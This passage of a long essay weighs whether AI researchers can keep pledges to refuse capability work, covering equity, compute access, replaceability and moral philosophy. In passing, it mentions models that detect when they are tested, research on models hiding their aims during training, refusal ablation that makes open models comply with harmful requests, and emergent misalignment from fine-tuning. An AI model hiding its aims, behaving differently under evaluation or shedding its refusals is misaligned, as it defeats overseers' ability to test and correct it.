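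Evidence from outside AI suggests that wealth has a real but modest effect on how much people work. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini et al., 2017) found that Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize. Most people who suddenly have more money seem to carry on working. But a pledger is deciding what to work on, which may be easier for a rich person to change than how much they work.

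Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared American companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls soon after they file, so he used those falls to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave the companies that had listed, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. This fits the view that wealth makes people more willing to leave an employer, although a public company may also be a less interesting place to invent things. None of those companies paid its ordinary staff as much as Anthropic does.

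### What departures after the lock-up could show

By early December 2026, it was too soon to tell which effect would be stronger at Anthropic. Employees had been able to sell at most a tenth of their stock. The weeks after the 2026 results will be more informative, and the timing of departures could help show what had been keeping people there.

If many people leave just after their shares vest, they had probably stayed to avoid forfeiting them. If they leave when the lock-up ends, they were more likely waiting for cash, because they would have kept those shares even if they had left earlier. If few people leave on either date, that would suggest that most staff like the work, believe in the company or expect the shares to rise. The evidence would be especially strong if the 600 or so richest employees stayed, since they least need another year's pay.

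For restraint pledges, where people go matters even more. An employee who sells her shares may join another lab, or start her own AI company and do more capability work than before. Only departures to safety research, other fields or retirement would suggest that wealth makes restraint easier, and some of those people would be leaving because they were tired. It would help to know what they had said about AI risk before the listing, and the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* record this for some of them.

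SpaceX could also be a useful comparison. Fortune reported that roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees had stakes worth more than $100 million after the company's own listing. Most people at SpaceX don't do AI research, so if they left at the same rate as Anthropic's newly rich staff, worries about AI would probably not be the reason.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit papers

Shares can be at risk even after they vest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's exit papers for departing staff included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Staff who refused to sign could lose vested equity.

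Kokotajlo refused, even though he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later put its value at about $1.7 million. Those figures imply that he was willing to let his family's net worth fall from roughly $2 million to $300,000 so that he could speak freely. If utility is logarithmic in wealth, someone with $40 million would have to give up $34 million to make an equal sacrifice.

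In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known the papers contained a provision allowing it and was embarrassed that they did. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. The company had also told at least one departing employee that people who didn't sign might be unable to take part in future share sales. Being excluded from these sales can make vested equity in a private company almost useless, since there may be no other way to sell it.

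OpenAI gave way within days. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. So Kokotajlo could keep his equity, and he went on criticising the company. In June he joined other current and former lab employees in an open letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk.

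His refusal cost him little or nothing in the end, but he couldn't have known that at the time. The relevant amount for judging how firmly people hold to their principles is therefore the $1.7 million he expected to lose. The case is weaker evidence about pledges not to do capability work, because he was defending his right to speak and had already decided to leave. It does show that a pledger should read her contract before assuming that her vested shares are safe. If the company can cancel them or exclude her from share sales, the equity term in her keeping condition may be several times larger than if she counted only her unvested shares.

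Publicity was also a major reason for OpenAI's reversal. Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose the agreements, and others who had signed them were then free to speak. Someone leaving a less famous company, or leaving for reasons that interested journalists less, might not have got the same result.

### Jacob Coxon's two months

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and resigned four months later, in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he lost all of it. He kept his OpenAI equity.

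In his resignation post, which had more than 115 million views, he warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also said that models were becoming harder to monitor and could now detect when someone was testing them. He mentioned his forfeited shares to show that he wasn't advertising the company: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

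Nobody has disclosed the size of Coxon's grant. If it was $4 million, as in the example, he could have waited two months and given the same warning after receiving $500,000 in shares. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. Coxon's timing is therefore unusually good evidence that he meant what he said. He seems to have thought either that the warning was urgent or that owning the shares would make it less believable.

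It is harder to say how much the loss hurt him. His OpenAI equity may have been worth a lot, and money from a previous lab makes it easier to leave the next one. That fits the prediction that wealth makes further pay matter less, but one case can't establish it, particularly when the value of neither holding is public.

In November, Coxon questioned his decision to leave and raised the possibility of returning, in remarks that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI recorded. He had resigned only two months earlier, giving up all his Anthropic shares. Such a sacrifice is good evidence of what someone believes at the time, but much weaker evidence of what he will do a year later. The loss also gives him no financial reason to stay away, since the shares are gone whether he returns or not. If he did go back, he would presumably get a new grant, so staying away would continue to cost him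 money.

People can regret leaving a lab for reasons that have little to do with pay. They may think they would have had more influence inside, or that someone less careful took over their work. Those are changes in H and r in the keeping condition, and better pay at a nonprofit wouldn't reverse them.

### Whether a critic should keep the shares

Kokotajlo kept equity in the company he criticised, and Coxon kept equity in a competitor of the company he had just left. Some people will trust them less for that, because AI shares gain value when investors expect AI to be powerful, and a warning that AI might end humanity implies that it is very powerful. Coxon was answering this suspicion when he insisted that the warning wasn't a marketing stunt. Critics could also object that he still owns shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from damage to Anthropic, although a warning about everyone who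 builds AI could easily hurt both companies.

A former employee who still holds shares is unlikely to issue a warning simply for profit. If she has $2 million in shares and her warning somehow raises their price by 1%, she gains $20,000. If it leads to strict regulation instead, she could lose far more. A critic who calls for rules that would lower the value of her own shares is arguing against her financial interest, which should make her more believable. Suspecting a profit motive is more reasonable when she calls for rules that would mainly burden her old employer's competitors.

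Retained shares can also pay for independence. An employee with $10 million in vested stock, about the median that Hill's estimates imply, would have $5 million if tax took half when she sold. Spending 4% of that a year would give her $200,000, equal to the nonprofit salary assumed earlier, without relying on an employer or donor. She could refuse lab offers for years, criticise whom she likes and work on safety without pay. In the keeping condition, this money serves as backing, though it comes from the company whose work she has given up.

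A critic who can sell her shares can fairly easily remove her conflict of interest and keep her independence. She can sell them, put the money into something unrelated to AI and tell people she has done so. Someone who left Anthropic in November 2026 could do this with only a tenth of her stock. Until the lock-up ends, the best she can do about the rest is disclose it.

Current lab employees probably have a bigger conflict of interest than former ones. An employee with $6 million of unvested stock loses it if she resigns, and perhaps also if she is fired for her criticism. A former employee with $6 million of vested stock can usually say what she likes. If people distrust the former employee's warnings because of her shares, they also have reason to ask about the current employee's shares before accepting her reassurances.

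## Access to computing power as part of the reward

An employee whose shares have made her rich enough to leave a lab would still struggle to continue her research elsewhere, because much of it runs on very large clusters of chips and on the lab's unreleased models. In the keeping condition, C is the value she puts on this lost access. C is separate from the pay gap because a higher salary elsewhere often can't replace the access.

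Suppose a researcher studies whether models learn to hide their aims during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. She trains several copies of a model, varying one thing in each, and compares them as they learn. She may be able to do this with the newest model at a lab, while at a nonprofit she could repeat the experiment on a smaller one. But if the behaviour appears only in more capable models, she would find nothing in the smaller one and couldn't tell whether the newest model hides its aims. An extra $500,000 in salary wouldn't get her access, because labs don't sell outsiders the chance to retrain their unreleased models.

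### What it costs to match a lab's AI agents

Other parts of the loss do have a price. Lab researchers now hand much of their coding and many of their experiments to AI agents, and anyone can buy access to the released models that power such agents. In October 2026 OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Matching that from outside the company would cost $600,000 for 250 working days, or $876,000 for all 365 days of the year, since agents can also work at weekends.

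The median was much lower in the summer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the two August figures below, both as minimums.

| OpenAI researcher | Agent use per day | Cost over 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August | $600 | $150,000 |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | $1.75 million |

The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. One more doubling would bring the yearly cost to $1.2 million. That pace can't last long, but any estimate of what it costs to keep up with a lab will go out of date quickly.

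A nonprofit with $10 million a year could employ 50 researchers at $200,000 each. If it also spent $600,000 a year on AI agents for each researcher, it could afford only 12.

The list price differs from C, however. OpenAI presumably pays less to run its models than it charges customers to use them, and researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to economise. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Some staff it interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

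The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people that gives a rough idea of what agents are worth to a team. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the colleagues were also gone for only three months, a team of ten would have been about as happy with six people and the agents as with all ten people and no agents. At $1 million a year each, the four missing colleagues would have cost $1 million for the quarter, or about $167,000 for each person who remained. That is about $670,000 per remaining person a year, surprisingly close to the list price. But the trade was hypothetical, and a researcher may value agents highly at work without being willing to give up that much of her own pay.

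Some researchers might break their pledges even if they valued computing power at only a small part of this sum. The professor in the earlier example had reasons to keep his promise that were worth $350,000 to him, and he faced a pay gap of $250,000. He would therefore defect if he valued the lost computing power at more than $100,000, which is one-sixth of the yearly cost of matching the computing power of OpenAI's median researcher.

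### Chips and training runs

Researchers outside the labs also have far fewer accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In March 2024 The Washington Post reported that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 for all its work, while Meta aimed to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Neither number is per researcher, and Meta used many of its chips to serve customers, but adjusting for both could hardly close a gap of about 5,000 to one.

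Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. Stanford's 68 chips would have taken more than 50 years to train it, even if they were all as fast as Meta's.

Public computers can narrow the gap. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips of roughly the same generation and could have done that training run in about eight months with no other users. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers free time on public and donated machines, but they have to apply for it and share the machines with many others. Meanwhile, OpenAI wrote in September that its available computing power had grown significantly since 2025 but still limits its progress.

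Safety researchers seldom need to train a frontier model from scratch, so these comparisons exaggerate what most of them would lose. Adjusting a finished model usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it.

### The biologists who took less money to publish

Scientists have long accepted lower pay in exchange for things they value in their work. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured this by surveying biologists, mostly postdocs, who were looking for permanent research jobs. He used 166 offers to 66 people, each of whom had at least two. The average salary offered was about $62,000.

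Comparing offers made to the same person matters because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. In an invented example, an ordinary biologist can earn $60,000 at a company that lets her publish or $75,000 at one that doesn't. A star can earn $80,000 with publishing or $100,000 without. If the star takes the job with publishing and the ordinary biologist takes the one without, an outsider sees salaries of $80,000 and $75,000 and concludes that publishing jobs pay better. Yet each was offered 25% more to give up publishing.

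Stern found this kind of distortion in his data. Permission to publish made almost no difference to salary when he ignored who had received each offer, but when he compared offers made to the same person, jobs that allowed publication paid about 25% less, or roughly $15,000 a year at the average salary. Jobs that let biologists continue their own research projects also paid less, though some of that difference came from the type of employer.

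The 25% figure rests on little data. Over 90% of the offers allowed publication, so only about ten offers with a recorded answer prohibited it. When Stern looked only at jobs outside academia, the discount fell to about 13% and was only marginally significant. Biologists in the late 1990s may also have cared more about publishing than AI researchers do now. And an offer shows what an employer was willing to pay rather than the least the scientist would have accepted.

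Stern also asked about equipment, and the biologists don't seem to have accepted lower pay to get better equipment. Offers came with about 10% more pay for each extra point on a five-point scale of access to cutting-edge equipment. This relationship disappeared among non-academic offers, so it may only reflect differences between universities and companies.

In his questionnaire, he described one job with an ideal research environment and another with a barely acceptable one, and asked how much more the second would have to pay. This question would suit AI researchers well. If the two jobs differed only in computing power, the answer would be a direct estimate of C.

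### When one employer offers both

A scientist who chose a university over a company in the 1990s gave up money but kept her freedom to publish and pursue her own ideas, and she might have had equipment as good as the company's. A frontier lab can now offer researchers both much higher pay and much better equipment than a university can. Pay and computing power tend to rise together, because more computing power makes a good researcher's judgement more valuable to the lab.

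Universities and nonprofits still offer more freedom than labs, but that may not be enough to make up for the lower pay and lost computing power. If an AI researcher would give up 25% of a $1 million lab package for the right to publish, that right offsets $250,000 of the $800,000 she would lose by taking a $200,000 nonprofit job. Her beliefs about harm, her promise and any backing would have to offset the other $550,000 and the lost computing power. The freedom to choose a project is also worth less to a researcher who doesn't have the computing power to run it.

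### How safety research can drift into capability work

The need for computing power can also weaken a pledge without any obvious defection. A researcher who has promised not to do capability work might join a lab to study how people can supervise advanced models, which her pledge allows. She has to compete with other teams for chips, and proposals that would also help the next product are more likely to win them, so she starts to choose problems with some commercial use. Then a training run fails, and her manager asks her to help because she knows the code. If capability work starts at 10% of her time and rises by 10 percentage points every six months, it will take up half her time after two years.

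None of those steps looks much like breaking a promise, because her pledge concerns the main effect of her work and she can defend almost every project individually. She would notice the change more easily if she judged a year's work as a whole, or if she kept a record of which projects had used her computing time.

The available examples are anecdotes, and none follows one researcher's work closely enough to show this happening step by step. RLHF may be an example, but its developers could have foreseen its commercial value and still thought the work worthwhile. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote that he had played down the risks for years because he wanted to continue work he loved. He was a university professor, so this kind of self-deception can happen without access to a lab's computing power. He also quoted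 Jacob Coxon's description of lab colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried only to make their own part of it safe.

Researchers who join a lab for its computing power may not get to use it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team told reporters that it never received anything close to the promised share. Leike moved to Anthropic, another frontier lab.

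But a safety team at a lab short of chips has a good argument for staying, because if it leaves, the lab keeps the chips and may use them for capability research. Computing power moved easily between projects at OpenAI in August 2026, after the company restricted work on its Astra model because of possible cyber risks. Over the following week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that the total fell by about 2%. A safety researcher who gives up her chips could reasonably expect a colleague to be using them within days, perhaps for capability work.

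This argument is weaker if the lab buys extra chips for safety research, since a safety researcher's experiments then take no chips away from other work. It also does little to defend a researcher who has drifted into capability work, because she is using the chips for the work she meant to prevent.

### Safety research outside the labs

Much safety research doesn't need frontier access. Mathematical theory and policy research need little computing power, and a researcher can test how a released model behaves by paying for ordinary access. A pledger in one of these fields may have a C close to zero, apart from any agents she might want as assistants.

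Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, allow more invasive experiments. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 such models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found a pattern of internal activity that controlled whether a model refused a harmful request. Removing the pattern made the models mostly comply, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. This required reading and changing each model's internal activity, which ordinary paid access to a closed model doesn't allow.

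Outsiders can also alter some closed models through services the labs sell. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers found a similar but weaker effect in open-weight models, so others could study it without OpenAI's permission.

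These are important discoveries, and neither required a job at a frontier lab. They are less useful for questions about what the newest models do during training, or about behaviour that appears only in models more capable than any available outside the labs. Bengio, who wants safety researchers to leave the labs, concedes that staff there have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. His alternative is LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build safe AI. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. At $800,000 a year per researcher for salary and agents, that money would support 50 researchers for five years, before paying for any large training runs.

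Outside evaluators can sometimes study a lab without joining it. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR needed internal evidence from Anthropic to reach that judgement, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative. An evaluator who accepts such terms avoids capability work but gives up some freedom to publish, which the biologists Stern studied accepted lower pay to keep.

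## Does refusing matter if someone else will do the work?

A colleague who takes over a departing researcher's chips may take over her work too. If so, she has given up pay, shares and computing power for very little. The argument that she might as well have stayed goes like this:

1. If I refuse this work, another person will do it.
2. That person will do it as well as I would, or less carefully.
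3. Only differences in outcome matter morally.
4. So I may do the work, and if my replacement would be less careful, I should.

The claims about the replacement determine r, the replaceability term in the keeping condition. If a replacement is certain and would do exactly the same work, r is 1 and refusing prevents nothing. If the replacement would do more harm, r is above 1 and refusing makes things worse. Jacob Coxon came to worry about something like this after he left Anthropic, since less concerned people would carry on without him. A person can reject the moral claim that only outcomes matter, whatever the value of r.

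### Benjamin Todd's retreat

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She has saved fewer than 100 extra lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job if she hadn't.

The organisation's co-founder, Benjamin Todd, still thought this was a good argument in 2015, but he no longer thought it settled much. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he pointed out that an employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. Its first choice was presumably the best candidate, and may be much better than the next one, who would also leave another job undone. And even if half of a great harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a great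 harm.

Todd apologised for sometimes suggesting that a person's direct impact is close to zero, and for using this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. He had denied, in a comment on an essay by the programmer Ben Kuhn, that 80,000 Hours ever said this about harmful careers.

His advice was to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. A researcher with an offer from a lab could ask how long the post has been open and whether the project would go ahead without her. The recruiter has a reason to exaggerate how much the lab needs her, but if he says the post has been empty for eight months, it probably isn't one that anyone could fill.

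### How many jobs disappear when one researcher withdraws

Economists can express "someone else will do it" as a number between 0 and 1, which depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity, e_d, is the percentage of jobs that employers cut when pay rises by 1%. The supply elasticity, e_s, is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to do the work when pay rises by 1%.

Suppose there are 1,000 capability researchers, e_d is 1 and e_s is 0.5. One of them withdraws, so the labs are a person short and bid up pay. Each 1% rise in pay would make the labs drop 10 jobs and attract 5 new people, which would close a gap of 15. The actual gap is one person, so pay rises by only a fifteenth of 1%. That gets rid of 10/15 of a job and brings in 5/15 of a person. Employment therefore falls by about 0.67, and a newcomer makes up the other 0.33. In general, when one worker withdraws, employment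 falls by

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses this fraction to show how applicants and firms divide the gains when someone joins a labour market. The table applies it to someone withdrawing from one.

| Case | e_s | e_d | Fall in employment | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed headcount | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal responses | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worked example | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
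| Fixed supply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a fixed headcount, the lab employs exactly 50 people on a team and will pay whatever it takes to fill the last place. Medical training in Britain is similar, because the number of places is more or less fixed and good applicants outnumber them. With a fixed supply of workers, nobody else who can do the work will take the job at any salary, so every refusal leaves a job empty.

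80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, by the economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, explains the loss of two-thirds of a job as an average. A firm may not react when one worker withdraws, but if it reacts when 1,000 do, each of them accounts for a thousandth of the reaction on average.

The formula's reliability depends on elasticities that are hard to measure. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan found few estimates for particular occupations, and those few disagreed. One study of nurses put the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. If e_d is 1, employment falls by 0.21 when a nurse withdraws under the highest of these estimates, and by 0.91 under the lowest. Todd guessed 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

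There seem to be no estimates of how many more AI researchers higher pay brings in. Labs have raised their offers enormously and are still competing for many of the same people, which suggests that higher pay adds few experts within a year or two. Over a decade it can add many more, because it influences what students choose to study. When a researcher refuses capability work, most of that work may therefore go undone at first, but much less of it later.

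The formula also implies that a boycott becomes harder to sustain as more researchers join it. If 10% of capability researchers withdrew, pay in the worked example would rise by about 6.7%, so anyone refusing a $1 million job would give up about $67,000 more a year.

### Labs that hire everyone above a bar

Kuhn doubted that many firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill. He said the trading firm Jane Street, for example, hired as many qualified people as it could find. Taking a job there would therefore not displace anyone. In the formula, e_d is then infinite, and each refusal reduces employment by one full job. Frontier labs may hire their best researchers in much the same way.

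A commenter who signed as Paul, apparently Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, asked how such a firm sets its hiring bar. It presumably hires people who will make it money. If enough good people leave the industry, there is more profitable work for those who remain, and candidates just below the bar become worth hiring, so the firm lowers it a little. The bar would look fixed to the firm's recruiters, but in the long run the firm would behave much as the supply-and-demand model predicts.

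This seems right over several years. In the short run, a lab may prefer to leave a post empty rather than hire someone it rejected last month, especially when a bad experiment can waste millions of dollars of computing power. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also thought that hiring above a bar was more plausible for specialised, senior posts than for junior ones. If so, a lab would lose more when an engineer who has run three large training runs refuses than when a new graduate does.

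### The replacement's skill and previous job

The share of workers replaced isn't yet r, because the replacement may do more or less harm than the person who refused. Call the share replaced s, and let q be the harm the replacement would do for each unit of harm she would have done. Then

r = s × q

In the worked example, s is a third. If the replacement is only 80% as good at capability work, and harm is proportional to skill, r is about 0.27. The professor from the earlier example put r at 0.8, so refusing was worth $200,000 to him. If r were 0.27, refusing would be worth about $730,000.

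A careless replacement does more harm than the researcher who refused, which raises q, the replacement's relative harm, above 1. But refusing does harm overall only if s × q is more than 1, where s is the share of withdrawals that lead to a replacement. If a third do, the replacement would have to be over three times as harmful as the researcher who refused, or over twice as harmful if half do. People who say that someone worse would take their place often assume, without saying so, that the place will certainly be filled.

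The replacement's old job matters too. If he comes from another frontier lab, that lab now has the vacancy, which is why the formula should cover all capability work and not just one company. The world probably loses little if he leaves a trading firm, but it may lose a lot if he leaves safety research. Suppose the professor values a year of safety research at $600,000. A one-in-three chance that the replacement comes from safety research is then an expected loss of $200,000, which reduces the value of refusing from about $730,000 to about $530,000.

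If a researcher who refuses capability work takes a safety job instead, she can count that work in favour of refusing, but she is replaceable there too. A nonprofit with money for 12 researchers will employ 12 whether or not she applies, so she adds only the difference between her work and what the next candidate would have done.

### How a researcher can be both replaceable and worth a fortune

Labs pay some researchers as though nobody else could do their work, so it is odd to claim that the work would go ahead just the same without them. A manager who offers a researcher $10 million to stay, but tells her that leaving would make no difference, seems to be wrong about either her value to the lab or the effect of her leaving.

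Epoch AI's example of the lab with ten experiments shows how he could be partly right about both. A superstar learned something useful from three of the experiments and a very good researcher from two. If the very good researcher replaces the superstar, the lab still gets two-thirds of the results, so r is 0.67. Yet the missing result was worth almost $500 million to the lab, which can justify a very large salary even though the result is a small part of a very expensive project.

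A lab also pays researchers partly to keep them from joining rivals. If a researcher moves from OpenAI to Google, the move helps Google compete with OpenAI, but AI as a whole advances about as fast as before. A pledger who leaves the field doesn't strengthen a rival, so a lab might pay less to keep her than to keep a colleague who would otherwise join Google.

If a researcher's refusal only delays a discovery by three months, the company may lose billions it would have earned from being ahead. The public gains little from the delay unless someone uses the time to make the discovery safer.

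High pay is still some evidence against complete replaceability. A lab that pays a researcher $1 million a year when it could hire another applicant for $300,000 must expect her to be worth roughly $700,000 a year more. The lab could be wrong, or overpaying out of fear. But if she were fully replaceable (r = 1), it would have little reason to pay the difference.

### When the replacement is an AI agent

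Software may increasingly replace researchers who refuse capability work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

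Those are percentages of the tasks that researchers handed to agents, and they presumably handed over tasks they thought agents could do. So the figures don't mean that agents could do 46% of a researcher's job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI also insisted humans are still central to AI development.

The agents' work also seems to lead to better models. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the recent speed-up in progress on Anthropic's models.

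AI agents make the elasticity formula misleading. If a lab can switch to agents when researchers become scarce, it will cut more jobs for each rise in pay, so e_d goes up and the formula gives a larger fall in employment. But the agents do the work instead, so the amount of research falls by less than the number of researchers. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan warned that people should ultimately care about an industry's output, not how many people it employs, and that warning applies here.

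Suppose AI agents could do 40% of a researcher's work without her, and a human replacement would do 27% of the rest, as in the earlier example. Then r is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.27, or about 0.56, roughly double its earlier value.

This evidence suggests that researchers are losing leverage. Before June, OpenAI's research organisation used less agent time than human time. By mid-August, it was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a student promises today never to take a lab job, that job might no longer exist when she graduates.

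There is also a good argument that the people who remain are gaining leverage. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck as agents take over the easier ones.

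Suppose a project used to take a researcher 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and running experiments and 20 spent deciding what to try and what the results meant. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, and judgement takes up 71% of her time instead of 20%. She can now finish about 3.6 projects in 100 days, so the lab loses about 3.6 projects when she refuses, instead of one.

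In the keeping condition, that would make her H about 3.6 times as large. For automation to reduce the harm she can prevent by refusing, r would have to rise enough to outweigh this increase, from 0.27 to more than about 0.8. In the example above, r is only 0.56.

Economists have a similar disagreement about work in general. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider one future in which AI changes which kinds of expertise are valuable, and another in which machines make human expertise economically worthless. AI researchers could experience the first and then the second. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and objected that the company had overlooked the chance that AI research might speed up substantially before it is fully automated. During such a period, a few people would direct a lot of very fast research, and their refusal might matter more than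 any researcher's does now.

That is probably the better guess for people who decide what a lab should work on. Someone who mainly watches training runs is already losing leverage. The people who choose the work may not keep theirs for long if agents learn to make those decisions too.

### George and the keener chemist

Philosophers have mostly discussed cases in which a replacement is certain. The best known is in Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and his wife's work is straining the family. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

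George's r is above 1, because in Williams's example someone worse is certain to take the job if George refuses. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, should therefore tell him to take it. FIU's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* reports that Williams thought this was utilitarianism's answer.

Williams objected to how a utilitarian would reach the answer, and his objection didn't depend on the answer being wrong. In a companion example, where a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth himself, Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right. But George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian counts that commitment as one preference among many, which George must drop as soon as another man's ambitions change the total. Williams thought a person who reasons this way can hardly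 have commitments at all. Such a person loses what Williams called integrity, meaning a unity between what someone cares about and what he does.

On this view, it matters who does the work as well as whether it gets done. If George refuses the job and his rival develops a new nerve agent, George has failed to prevent something terrible, whereas taking the job would make developing nerve agents his own project. An AI researcher who thinks her lab may cause a catastrophe could make the same argument about joining the next training run.

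A consequentialist can answer that George is putting his own integrity ahead of other people's welfare. If the rival's zeal means that 50 more people die, it would be strange to tell their families that George's integrity was worth it. This reply seems strong when the numbers are known, but they rarely are. A vague fear that someone worse might take over is a much weaker reason to take the job than the certainty Williams stipulates.

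George also has fewer choices than most AI researchers. Gauthier objects in *Bernard Williams and Moral Dilemmas* that even a frail chemist could surely find work testing soil or water. Whether or not that is a fair objection to a thought experiment, someone who can get a frontier-lab job can nearly always get another well-paid one, so she usually can't claim that her children will suffer if she refuses.

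### Jonathan Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover addressed the replaceability argument in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He was much more sympathetic to consequentialism than Williams was, but he thought the argument often fails on consequentialist grounds.

Glover first separated the argument that someone else will do the work from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that if 100 similar acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, a researcher can't excuse herself by saying she is only one of 5,300 people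 at Anthropic.

The bandit example doesn't rebut the claim that someone else would do the work anyway. Glover thought the question "What if everyone did that?" doesn't rebut it either. For a scientist considering weapons work, a fair version of the question has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they had all refused, so the question again suggests that refusing makes no difference.

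Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for something useful to do, while the people competing for the job may not care whether their work is useful. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons work if he takes the job, and a little worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him criticise the field without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job to slow the research down would mean deceiving people every day, and Glover doubted that a person could confine that habit to work.

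Glover used the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When a small party wins more votes, other people start to think it can win and vote for it too. A resignation from a lab could start a spiral if it makes the next one easier. Nobody can predict whether a spiral would start or how many resignations it would take, but a consequentialist should consider the chance.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) addresses a related problem. If an act is wrong only when it makes a difference, consequentialism seems unable to condemn acts that are harmful only in large numbers. Kagan responds by considering the chance that a particular act triggers the harm. Suppose a lab will delay a training run by a month if ten key people leave, but not at all if fewer do. A researcher who doesn't know how many others will leave might estimate a 5% chance that she would be the tenth. Her refusal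 would then delay the run by 5% of a month on average, even though it would most likely delay nothing.

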